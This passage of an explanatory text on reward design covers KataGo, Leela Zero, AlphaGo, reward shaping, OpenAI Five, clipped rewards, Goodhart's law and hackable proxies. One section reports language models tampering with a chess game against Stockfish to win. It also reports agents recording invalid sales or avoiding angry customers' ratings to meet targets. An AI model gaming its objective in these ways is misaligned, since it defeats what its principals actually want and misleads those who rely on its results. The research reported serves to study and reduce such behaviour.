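With x₀ = 0 and c = 0.4, the formula gives White's safe move an expected value of about 0.80 and the ambitious one about 0.51, so KataGo would play safe, as would a program trained only on wins. But the score term can also lead KataGo to choose a move that is less likely to win. With the same settings, a certain win by half a point is worth 1.007, and a gamble between winning by 20.5 and losing by 9.5 is worth more than that if it wins at least 91.3% of the time. KataGo would therefore accept nearly a 9% chance of losing in return for 20 more points, while a player who cared only about the result would take the certain win. A smaller c reduces the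 risk KataGo will take.

KataGo also uses the score as a prediction target. Its network learns to predict the final margin and who will own each point on the board, in addition to who will win. In a shorter training run without these predictions, the program took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. Wu argues that errors in the ownership prediction show which part of the board the network misjudged, while a network trained only on the result has to infer this. The agent can learn from these predictions without being rewarded for winning by more points.

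KataGo became stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's version of AlphaGo's successor, winning 239 of 400 games in one match after training with about a fiftieth of the computation. So an agent can reach superhuman play when its reward depends partly on the score. Wu tested the effect of removing several other components, but not the score term, so we can't tell whether that term made KataGo stronger or weaker.

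### The Leela Zero Score experiment

Go programmers have long said that training on the score alone doesn't work. They usually argue that one point can decide who wins, which would make learning unstable. Pasqualini and his colleagues found no published evidence either way, so they tested the claim.

They took Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, and replaced the result with the final margin. To save computing time they used a board of 9 lines by 9, on which the margin can be anything from −81 to 81, and divided it by 81. Training then repeated the following cycle:

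1. The current network played 2,000 games against itself.
2. A new network learned from the recent games to predict the final margin and choose moves.
3. The new network played 400 games against the best one so far, and replaced it if it won at least 55%.

Pasqualini and colleagues wanted a program that won by maximising its score. They rewarded score margin in training but based promotion on wins. They enlarged the network whenever progress stalled, and had decided in advance to stop after 40 cycles in a row without a promotion. They reached that point after 1.4 million games.

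The best network then played fifteen games against Carlo Metta, a strong amateur on the research team, and lost fourteen. The program examined 400 positions per move in ten games and 20,000 in the other five, which included its only win. Several times it had a clear advantage but failed to keep it. In balanced positions, it played to increase its margin when it could have won narrowly, and it lost by attacking recklessly. It also seemed to avoid sacrificing a few stones for a better result later.

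The researchers compared the score-trained program with SAI, a program they had previously trained on wins on the same size of board. They used Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. The best score-trained network won 98.5% of its games against a version of SAI rated around 2,000, 48% against one rated around 3,000 and 15.5% against one rated around 3,500. After about 200,000 training games, the score-trained program stayed roughly 1,500 points behind SAI at the same stage of training, a gap at which it would be expected to win about one game in 5,600. The last enlargement of the network, after about 900,000 games, brought no real improvement.

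Pasqualini and colleagues regard this as direct evidence of the limits of training on the score, and the play against Metta fits the theory that an agent maximising its expected margin should risk a narrow win for a larger one. But this was one training run, and nobody knows how much a second would have differed. Metta also played the same program fifteen times and could learn its habits.

Some of the weakness may have come from the conversion. Programs of this type choose which move to examine next by taking each move's estimated value and adding a bonus for unexplored moves. Leela Zero's values run from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. After the division by 81, a five-point difference between two moves is only about 0.06. If the bonus remained as large as before, it may have outweighed real differences between moves. A run with a larger scale for the score would show whether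 this mattered.

The small board also makes it harder to generalise. On 9 by 9, a single fight can involve most of the stones, so an attempt to gain a few points can easily put the whole game at risk. A player on the full board has more chances to recover. Because the ratings count only wins, they don't show which program would collect more points over a long match, which is what matters if margin is the true objective.

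SAI can estimate the winning margin even though its only training feedback is who won. For each position, it learns a curve that gives the chance of winning with different numbers of bonus points, and it can estimate the margin from that curve. A designer who wants to know both the chance of winning and the margin therefore doesn't have to use the raw margin as the reward.

### Predicting experts and beating them

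Go also shows how a program can improve at winning without being trained to predict better moves. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) built two policy networks with the same structure for AlphaGo. They trained one to predict the human player's move in 30 million positions from an online Go server. On positions it had not seen, this imitation network predicted the expert's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the previous best result from other research groups.

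The other network began as a copy of the first. It then trained by playing against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 until the end of the game. After this training, it won more than 80% of its games against the first network. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program at the time, although Pachi simulated 100,000 games per move and the network didn't look ahead. An earlier network trained only to predict moves had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

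Accuracy at predicting expert moves was still informative, since small improvements in the imitation network's accuracy went with large improvements in AlphaGo's strength. But accuracy counts every disagreement with the expert equally, as it counted every error equally in medical screening, whether the network chose another good move or one that loses the game. A network that matches the expert on 99 of 100 moves can still lose because of one disastrous error.

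The network trained on wins was the stronger player, but the network trained to imitate human moves worked better as part of AlphaGo. AlphaGo used a policy network to suggest moves for its search to examine. Silver and colleagues presume that human players consider a varied set of good moves, while training on wins concentrates on the single best one. That variety could matter because the search can correct the network's ranking. Suppose the best move has a 60% chance of being the network's first choice and a 90% chance of being among its top five. When the best move is in the top five but isn't the first choice, the search can still find it, but only if the network gives it some probability.

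But the policy that had learned from wins was more useful for judging positions. AlphaGo used a third network to estimate who would win, and this network worked better when the developers trained it on that policy's games. AlphaGo also needed a fast policy to play simulated games out to the end. The one it used predicted only 24.2% of expert moves but took 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the imitation network. The developers could find the best combination only by testing the complete program. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, then beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none.

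### Language models told to win

A win on the board counts as success only if the player got it by making legal moves. Chess programs such as Shannon's can't win any other way, because legal moves are the only actions they can take. A language model working on a computer may be able to take other actions that produce a win.

In early 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, asked seven language models to win against Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any of them or any human. Some models tried to win by interfering with the game instead of playing it. TIME reported that OpenAI's o1-preview tried this in 37% of trials and DeepSeek R1 in 11%, without any hint to do so. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6% of trials. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after the researchers nudged them, and two newer OpenAI models, o1 and o3-mini, didn't try.

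The researchers warned that the percentages were approximate, partly because companies change their models without announcing it. o1-preview had interfered more often in preliminary tests, but the team left those results out after the rate fell. Heavy demand for R1 reduced its reasoning time, so its figure may be too low. According to Chess.com's article *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, interference also became more common when the instruction called the engine "powerful".

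Critics objected that the instruction was ambiguous. The models were told to win, but not to use only legal moves, and nothing indicated that the task was a tournament or a test of chess skill. Interfering with a game breaks no rule in some ordinary situations, such as checking chess software for faults. A person in an odd test against an opponent they couldn't beat might reasonably conclude that the solution was something other than normal play. Defenders of the study replied that chess has well-known rules and that most of the models followed them when given the same instruction. The critics answered that knowing the rules of chess didn't settle whether the task was a game of chess.

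In one trial, o1-preview wrote that its task was "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". This shows that the model distinguished winning fairly from winning, but took the instruction to permit either. The study is good evidence that "win" is an incomplete description of what most people want from a chess player, but weaker evidence that these models would cheat after being told not to.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner later tested that directly in other tasks, in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). They describe the chess study as a single toy setting and built eight settings of their own. In one, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. In another, a customer-service agent could protect its rating by not inviting angry customers to rate it. Every leading model they tested sometimes took such shortcuts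 in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and two Claude models least often.

Unclear instructions could explain part of this, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may have been unclear in places. But they point out that in most settings at least one model rarely took the shortcut, which suggests that the intended behaviour could be worked out. Training also made a difference. In four pairs of open models given the same instructions, the version with further reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks took shortcuts 32% to 170% more often.

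The researchers then told the models not to use the shortcut. The rate fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had started low. It dropped almost to zero in the sales task but fell much less in the programming tasks. These instructions named the exact shortcut. Users can do that only if they have already thought of it, so a warning in everyday use would probably work less well.

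## What can be done when success is too rare to learn from?

A weak chess program that plays against itself still wins some games, because its opponent is just as weak. In many other tasks, a beginner may never succeed. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on DoorKey-8×8, a simulated grid in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At the end of training, agents rewarded only for success reached the goal on 2.3% of runs.

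A reward that is zero almost everywhere is called a *sparse reward*. Suppose success takes ten correct actions in a row, with three actions to choose from each time. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 runs, and every other run returns 0. The simplest policy-gradient algorithm weights each action by the return of its run, so a batch of failures leaves the policy unchanged, even if some runs had nine correct actions. An agent that learns values also learns nothing from these runs if its estimates start at 0, because it already predicts their returns correctly.

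Sparse feedback can be enough if even a beginner receives it often. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), described an agent that learned to balance a simulated bicycle with only a penalty for falling over as feedback. A beginner falls on every run, and after varying lengths of time, so the agent could learn from each fall. It mastered balancing after about 500 falls. Randløv partly blamed the sparse feedback for the slow learning, but also saw the advantage that the designer only has to say which states are good or bad and doesn't need to know how to ride.

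### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) also wanted the agent to ride to a goal a kilometre away, which a beginner would hardly ever reach by accident. They therefore added a shaping reward for riding towards the goal, but in their first experiments they set no penalty for riding away from it. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage that Klassen (2016) quotes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It earned rewards while heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

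Four squares are enough to reproduce the mistake. A and B are side by side, with D above A and C above B, and the goal is just to the right of B. The agent starts at A. Like a bicycle, it can't reverse, but it can loop from A to B, C, D and back to A. The designer gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, plus a bonus of 1 for every step to the right. A step to the left has no penalty, and the discount factor is 0.99.

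Going straight to the goal earns a reward of 1 on the first step and 2 on the second, for a return of 1 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98. Circling forever earns the bonus on every fourth step, for a return of 1/(1 − 0.99⁴), or about 25.4. Without the bonus, going straight to the goal would return 0.99 and circling would return 0.

A penalty of 1 for each step to the left removes most of the gain from circling. The penalty comes two steps after the bonus, so discounting shrinks it slightly, and the agent still gains 1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02 on its first circuit.

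### Shaping rewards that cancel out

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a form of shaping that removes the profit exactly. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the usual reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The extra reward is the discount factor times the potential of the next state, minus the potential of the current state. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding this reward does not change which policies are optimal.

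To see why, add up the shaping rewards for an agent that starts in state s₀ and then visits s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, discounting them as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third takes that away. After n steps, only two terms are left:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the run ends in a state with a potential of 0, the first of these terms is 0. If the run never ends and γ is below 1, the term shrinks towards 0. Either way, shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀), which the agent's actions can't affect, so all policies keep their order. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, which matters because few agents find an optimal one.

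In the four-square example, let the potential be 1 at B and C, and 0 at A, D and the goal.

| | Bonus for progress | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B, towards the goal | 1 | 0.99 |
| B to C, sideways | 0 | −0.01 |
| C to D, away from the goal | 0 | −1 |
| D to A, sideways | 0 | 0 |
| Return from circling forever | 25.4 | 0 |
| Return from riding straight to the goal | 2.98 | 0.99 |

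A full circuit now returns 0.99 − 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.99² × 1 = 0. The straight ride returns 0.99, as it did before any shaping, but all of it now arrives on the first step. On the second step, the loss of B's potential cancels the reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

### Conditions and limits

The terms cancel only if the shaping reward uses the same discount factor as the task. The potential must also be 0 wherever a run can end. For example, if a run can end at the goal or in a shaft, and the designer gives the shaft a potential of 2, an agent that falls in after n steps keeps an extra 2γⁿ because no later shaping term cancels it. If γ = 1, the theorem also requires every policy to reach the end of the run eventually.

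According to the course notes *Inverse RL*, potential-based shaping rewards are the only form that is safe regardless of how the environment moves from state to state. Other forms may still be harmless in a particular environment. Murphy describes an extension in which the potential also depends on the agent's action.

The theorem doesn't cover how fast the agent learns. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two agents that keep a table of estimated values for each action in each state. One receives potential-based rewards, while for the other the designer instead adds the potentials to the starting estimates. Given the same experience, both agents make identical updates and choose their next actions with the same probabilities. In the four-square example, both agents have an error of 0.99 on the first step, calculated as 0.99 +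 0.99 × 0 − 0 for the first agent and 0 + 0.99 × 1 − 0 for the second.

A potential therefore works like an initial estimate of an evaluation function, which is why chess piece values can be useful as a potential but harmful as a reward for captures. A poor estimate can slow learning. Wiewiora warns that if the starting estimates are too low, the time an agent needs to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

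The ideal potential is the highest expected return available from each state. In the four-square example, this is 0.99 at A, 1 at B and 0.97 at C. With these potentials, each step of the straight ride gives a total reward of 0, while turning from B to C immediately gives −0.04, so the agent can find the best action by looking one step ahead. A designer who knew these values would already have solved the task, so in practice designers use rough estimates. For a grid on which four moves in five succeed, Ng, Harada and Russell took the distance to the goal, divided it by 0.8 and reversed the sign, so a square ten steps away has a potential of −12.5.

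Many designers use bonuses that have no such guarantee. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) found shaping in 13 of the 19 driving papers it reviewed, and warns that shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach. A designer who sees only the faster learning may not notice the loss, so the paper recommends keeping the shaping reward separate from the true reward and reporting both returns.

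### When the best reward differs from the designer's measure

Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but a real agent may never find that policy. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) therefore proposes choosing the reward by its results. The designer specifies a range of environments and a *fitness function* that scores the agent's whole life. The *optimal reward* is the one that leads to the highest average fitness across those environments when the agent learns from it. It depends on the agent as well as the task, and it need not resemble the fitness function.

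In one experiment, an agent lives on a grid with two boxes. Food appears only in closed boxes, and it escapes unless the agent opens the box and eats on the next step. Each meal adds 1 to fitness. In one version, there is no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so an agent rewarded only for eating has no reason to open boxes during that time.

The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave the agent −0.05 on most hungry steps but only −0.01 when a box was half open, so opening even an empty box was worthwhile. When food appeared, the agent already knew how to open boxes and immediately began to eat regularly. Agents with the best reward based on eating alone still had to learn to open them. In a companion experiment, the best reward penalised thirst, although only eating counted towards fitness.

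These results show that a limited learner can do better with a reward that differs from the designer's measure. But the best reward in the box experiment also included the information that opening boxes would later bring food, which the agent couldn't have discovered in the first half of its life. The researchers found this reward by simulating many complete lives and scoring each one. A designer who can't do that has to guess which behaviour will help later, as Randløv and Alstrøm did when they rewarded progress.

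In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis proposed a search that takes less computation and adjusts the reward during the agent's lifetime. Their argument, like that of Singh and colleagues, applies only to agents that are limited in some way. An agent that always found the optimal policy could do no better than with the designer's own measure as its reward. Even for a limited agent, the designer needs that measure to decide which reward is best.

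### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five was a program that played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, during which the program makes around 20,000 decisions for each character, so a reward for winning alone would be very sparse. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), project members who knew the game chose a more detailed reward at the start.

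When OpenAI Five learned to play the team game Dota 2, each character received a reward of 5 if its team won, 6 for destroying one of the enemy's barracks, 0.006 for each unit of gold it gained and −1 for dying. Berner and colleagues modelled this reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but they say that the guarantees of that method don't apply. For example, a character kept the reward for its gold after spending it, whereas with a potential based on current gold, it would have lost that reward when it spent the gold.

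They made three further adjustments:

- They subtracted the other team's average reward from each character's reward, so one team could gain only at the other's expense.
- They multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, because characters grow stronger and would otherwise earn most of their rewards late in the game. After half an hour, destroying a barracks was worth 6 × 0.6³ ≈ 1.3, while winning was still worth 5.
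- They shared part of each character's reward with its teammates. If one character earned 1 and the others nothing, half-sharing gave that character 0.6 and each teammate 0.1. Less sharing early in training made it easier for each character to learn from its own actions.

In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although its opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. The matches used only 17 of the game's 117 characters. Still, its success shows that hand-chosen shaping without any guarantee can produce excellent play. Its designers could check the result by the share of games won, a simple and undisputed measure of a kind that many other designers lack.

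They also trained a smaller version with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. To their surprise, it learned to beat a hand-written program consistently. On a rating scale where random play scores 0 and the hand-written program about 100, it reached 155, while the version that beat the champions reached 254. The smaller version learned much more slowly than a comparable agent with the shaped reward, so shaping saved time. Nobody ran the win-only version at full scale, so we don't know how strong it would have become.

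The win-only version also needed a different discount factor. The comparable agent with shaping had a horizon of 180 seconds, so a win 20 minutes away counted for about 0.1% of its value. An agent with frequent rewards can learn useful play without looking far ahead. For the win-only version, the researchers raised the horizon to an hour, so the same win counted for about 72%.

### Clipped rewards and short horizons

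Designers sometimes change a reward to suit the learning algorithm. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 doesn't change which policy is best, but it can make an algorithm fail, because larger rewards lead to larger changes in the network's parameters. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026), multiplying every reward by 1,000 lowered a standard agent's score on a simple game called Catch from 0.99 to 0.002.

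Atari games have this problem because some award points in ones and others in thousands. DQN, a program from 2015 that learned to play many Atari games with the same settings, avoided it by *clipping* rewards. Any reward above 1 became 1, and any below −1 became −1. But clipping changes the task, because when most rewards are at least 1, the agent maximises how often it scores rather than how many points it gets.

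van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, replaced clipping with a method called Pop-Art. It keeps a running estimate of the average and spread of the values the network is learning to predict, and uses them to bring these values to a standard size. Whenever the estimates change, it also adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions stay the same. The agent then learns from the game's real points. In the Catch experiment, Pop-Art raised the score with multiplied rewards from 0.002 to 0.996, although it didn't help when the rewards were a thousandth of their usual size.

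Removing clipping changed how the agents played. In Ms. Pac-Man, where a ghost can be worth up to 1,600 points and a pellet is worth 25, the agent with clipped rewards treated them alike, while the agent with Pop-Art learned to hunt ghosts and scored more. In Time Pilot, the agent with Pop-Art learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which brought many points and moved it to the next level, but the agent with clipped rewards shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. In 32 of the 57 games, the agent with Pop-Art did at least as well as the agent with clipped rewards.

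An agent trained on the real points can end up with fewer of them. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly attribute this to the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents consider only the next dozen or so seconds. A lower discount factor can make learning easier because the agent has less of the future to predict, but it also changes which behaviour is best.

Both changes can reverse a single choice. Suppose an agent in Ms. Pac-Man can either eat three pellets, one on each of the next three steps, or chase a ghost worth 400 points and catch it 200 steps later. If we ignore everything else in the game, the two choices are worth:

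| How the designer counts points | Three pellets | Ghost |
|---|---|---|
| The game's own score | 75 | 400 |
| Clipped rewards, no discounting | 3 | 1 |
| Real points, γ = 0.999 | 75 | 327 |
| Real points, γ = 0.99 | 74 | 54 |

The ghost is the better choice by the game's score, but the pellets are the better choice for an agent with clipped rewards, and also for an agent with unclipped rewards and a discount factor of 0.99. Potential-based shaping cannot correct the second agent's choice, because it preserves the best policy for whatever discount factor the designer has chosen.

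Still, a designer may have good reasons to clip rewards. According to *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), agents trained on many Atari games at once without clipping or Pop-Art learned nothing on at least half of them. An agent with a slightly wrong objective can be more useful than one that learns nothing, as long as the designer judges the agent by the game's real score.

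### Shaping in 2025 and 2026

Wang and colleagues (2026) note that most shaping still consists of simple bonuses, such as 0.2 for picking up a key. In simulated robotics, designers often reward every step. For example, the standard reward for a hopping robot combines forward speed with a bonus for staying upright and a deduction for effort. For a robot arm, the shaping reward may depend on how much closer the hand has moved to its target.

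Designers can now ask a language model to write the shaping reward. In DoorKey-8×8, Wang and colleagues had a model write a reward function, trained an agent on it for 500 runs, and gave the model the results so it could revise the function, up to three times. If an agent earned a high shaped reward but rarely reached the goal, the feedback included a warning that the agent might be collecting bonuses instead of finishing the task. With the revised rewards, the success rate rose from 2.3% to 97.6%.

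Shaping lowered performance in some tasks where agents already succeeded often. On a smaller version of the same grid, agents succeeded 99.8% of the time without shaping and 85.3% with a reward that the language model wrote in one attempt. In a task that required crossing a gap in lava, the one-attempt reward lowered the success rate from 64.4% to 38.2%, and revising the reward raised it only to 54.4%. Revision also did not reliably improve the performance of simulated running and hopping robots, which already received a reward at every step.

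Language models have the same difficulty when they train on problems that are too hard for them. He and colleagues studied a learning algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. If every answer in the group is wrong and earns 0, the model learns nothing from that question. One response is to score the reasoning steps as well as the answer, using what Murphy calls a process reward model.

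A fixed reward for every step that looks correct would repeat the bicycle mistake, because a model could get more reward by writing more steps. A designer could instead make the reward for each step equal to the change in the estimated chance of reaching the right answer. Suppose the estimate starts at 0.2, rises to 0.5 after one step, drops to 0.4 after another and becomes 1 when the final answer proves correct. The rewards are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.6, which add up to 0.8. Any correct answer to that question gets a total of 0.8 and any wrong one gets −0.2, however many steps the model writes. If an estimate is too high at one step, later rewards will be lower by the same amount.

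## Why can a high score go with a bad result?

CoastRunners is a video game about a boat race. Players earn points for hitting targets along the course, but not for getting further round it. OpenAI researchers who used the game to test learning algorithms assumed that the score would reflect how well an agent raced. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) reports that their agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20% higher than human players without needing to finish the race.

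Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, collected around 60 cases in which an agent met the literal terms of its objective without doing what the designer intended. They treat the boat's targets as a badly chosen shaping reward, like the bonus that sent the bicycle in circles. In another case, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm raised that face by flipping the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

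Both results count as successes if the aim is only to find out whether an algorithm can maximise a given number, but not if the aim is to get a stack of blocks. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a weaker algorithm might not have found the trick and might have stayed closer to the intended behaviour.

### Goodhart's law

The general problem is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, he discussed central banks that set targets for the quantity of money and suggested that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody tries to use it to control something. He described this as a throwaway remark, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, trace the better-known wording to the anthropologist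 Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

The law doesn't say why this happens. *Embedded Agency* (2019) repeats a list of four mechanisms that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant drew up in 2018:

- *Regressional*: the proxy is an imperfect guide to the goal, so the highest scores owe something to luck. A basketball team that picks players by height alone will get tall players, but not the best ones.
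- *Extremal*: the proxy follows the goal in ordinary cases but not in the unusual ones that strong optimisation reaches.
- *Causal*: the proxy and the goal usually rise together, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal.
- *Adversarial*: somebody with other aims learns what the measure is and manipulates it.

The boat race fits the extremal description. Among people who play the game as a race, those who hit more targets presumably also get further round the course. The agent's behaviour in the lagoon was outside the range of what those players do.

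### What picking the highest score does

The regressional effect needs no loophole at all. Suppose a designer scores many policies with a proxy and keeps the one with the highest score, where

score = true value + error

A policy can get a high score through a high true value, a large error in its favour, or both. Choosing the policy with the highest score therefore also selects for large errors in its favour, even if the errors average zero over all the policies.

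Let the true values and errors be independent, and let both follow normal distributions (bell curves) with an average of 0 and the same spread. Given only the total, we can't tell which part contributed more. By symmetry each contributes half on average:

expected true value = score / 2

When true value and noise have unequal spreads, the share of a high score that comes from true value is the variance of true value divided by the sum of the two variances. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes this as optimisation acting partly on the goal and partly on the noise.

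If both spreads are 1 and the designer compares 1,000 policies, the winner scores about 4.6 on average but has a true value of only about 2.3. A designer who could see true values would have found a policy worth about 3.2. The winner is still far better than a random policy, which is worth 0 on average. More searching also helps, since the best-scoring of only 10 policies would be worth about 1.1. If this kind of noise were the only problem, the true value would always rise with the proxy.

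*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of the law to handle, because a designer who knows the spreads can correct for them. Halving every score doesn't change which policy wins, but the correction can change the winner when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose policy A scores 3 with an error variance of 1, and policy B scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25. If true values have a variance of 1, A is worth 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 on average and B is worth 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so the designer should choose B.

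### When errors have heavy tails

In that example, half of the score was real because normally distributed errors are extremely rarely huge. Some other distributions have *heavy tails*, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the value grows.

Suppose the true values are unchanged, but the error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x³. This error has a variance of 0.75, which is less than that of the normally distributed error. The designer keeps every policy that scores above a cut-off.

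| Cut-off | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

To score above 10, a policy needs either a true value of about 9 or an error of about 10. The chance of a true value above 9 is about 1 in 10¹⁹, while the chance of an error above 10 is 1 in 1,000. Almost every policy that scores above 10 therefore does so because of its error, and its true value is ordinary. A score above 100 occurs about once in a million policies with the heavy-tailed error, but would practically never occur with normal errors. The policies that score above 100 are hardly better than ones picked at random.

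Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the cut-off eventually returns the average true value to its level without selection. If the error has a light enough tail and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit instead.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the effect *weak* when further selection becomes useless and *strong* when it does harm. In the table, raising the cut-off from 3 to 10 does harm if the error is heavy-tailed. Their rough rule for errors of this kind is that if a measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting fewer than about the top 49% can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99 the limit is 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. A training run that searches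 through millions of policies is far more selective than picking the top 1%.

Optimising the proxy stays useful when the true values have a heavier tail than the errors, because the top scores then come mostly from policies that really are exceptional. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls this case *benign*. But a designer seldom knows how heavy either tail is. Kwa and colleagues sampled the scores of two reward models for language models and found them mostly consistent with light tails, which suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are light-tailed too.

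Most of these results also assume that errors are independent of true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They found that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect if the goal and the error both have light tails. They also constructed a case with heavy-tailed errors in which too much optimisation does harm. The worst case is when the errors have their heaviest tails where outcomes are bad. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that selection can then make the expected true value fall without limit, even though the errors average zero at every level of true value.

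They also simulated a recommender system whose users become attached to whatever they have already seen. The proxy underestimated this attachment. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with users' true satisfaction. The version with the highest proxy score produced a satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. The model is very simple, so it shows only that a proxy can correlate well with true satisfaction overall and still give its highest score to a very bad version.

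A common precaution is to penalise a policy for moving away from a trusted starting policy, usually by using the *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action. Heavy tails can make this penalty ineffective. With the error described above, the starting policy has a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of an output whose error exceeds a million. If training raises that chance to 1 in 10,000, the average score rises by at least 100 while the average true value barely changes, yet the divergence is only about 0.003. Kwa and colleagues proved that such policies exist whenever the starting policy's scores have heavy tails, though training may not find them.

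*Correlated Proxies* (2024) recommends a different penalty, the chi-squared divergence, and applies it to how often the agent visits each state rather than to its choice of actions. This penalty is much larger for big increases in rare events, and would be about ten billion for the change just described.

### Proxies that can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer could be sure that improving the proxy never makes things worse. In their definition, a proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, A and B, for which

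proxy return of A > proxy return of B, but true return of A < true return of B

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the householder. The proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen. If the robot's policy is simply a list of rooms to clean, this proxy is not hackable. A list that scores higher has at least one more rewarded room and can lose only the kitchen, so it is never worth less to the householder. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the householder.

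Even the better proxy can be hacked when policies can act randomly. Suppose policy A cleans the attic on half of its runs and does nothing else, while policy B always cleans the kitchen. A has the higher proxy return (0.5, against 0 for B), but B has the higher true return (1, against 0.5 for A).

The same thing happens to almost every proxy:

1. If a proxy is not hackable but ranks policies differently from the true reward, the difference must involve a tie. Suppose the proxy ties A and B, although A is truly better.
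2. Unless the proxy gives every policy the same score, some policy C scores higher or lower than A and B.
3. If C scores higher, the agent can follow B with a small chance of switching to C for the whole run. This mixture scores higher than A on the proxy, and if the chance is small enough it is still truly worse.
4. If C scores lower, mixing a little of C into A gives a policy that scores lower than B on the proxy but is still truly better.

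A tie in the true reward leads to a reversal in the same way. The only proxies that avoid a reversal are therefore those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same score. This argument assumes that the agent can choose a whole policy at random at the start of a run. Skalse and colleagues proved the same result for agents that choose at random separately in each state. It still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or only policies that leave very little to chance.

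For a finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected a small gap in the theorem, which fails if the policies differ along only one dimension. For example, suppose the robot can clean the attic on none, half or all of its runs and can do nothing else. Every reward then rises with how often it cleans the attic, falls with it, or is the same for all three policies. The only proxy ranking that is neither constant nor the same as the true one is its exact reverse, which is hackable.

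The finite theorem guarantees only that some safe proxy exists for a given list of policies. Training does produce a finite number of policies, but a designer doesn't know in advance which ones, and has no reason to think that the proxy already chosen is a safe one.

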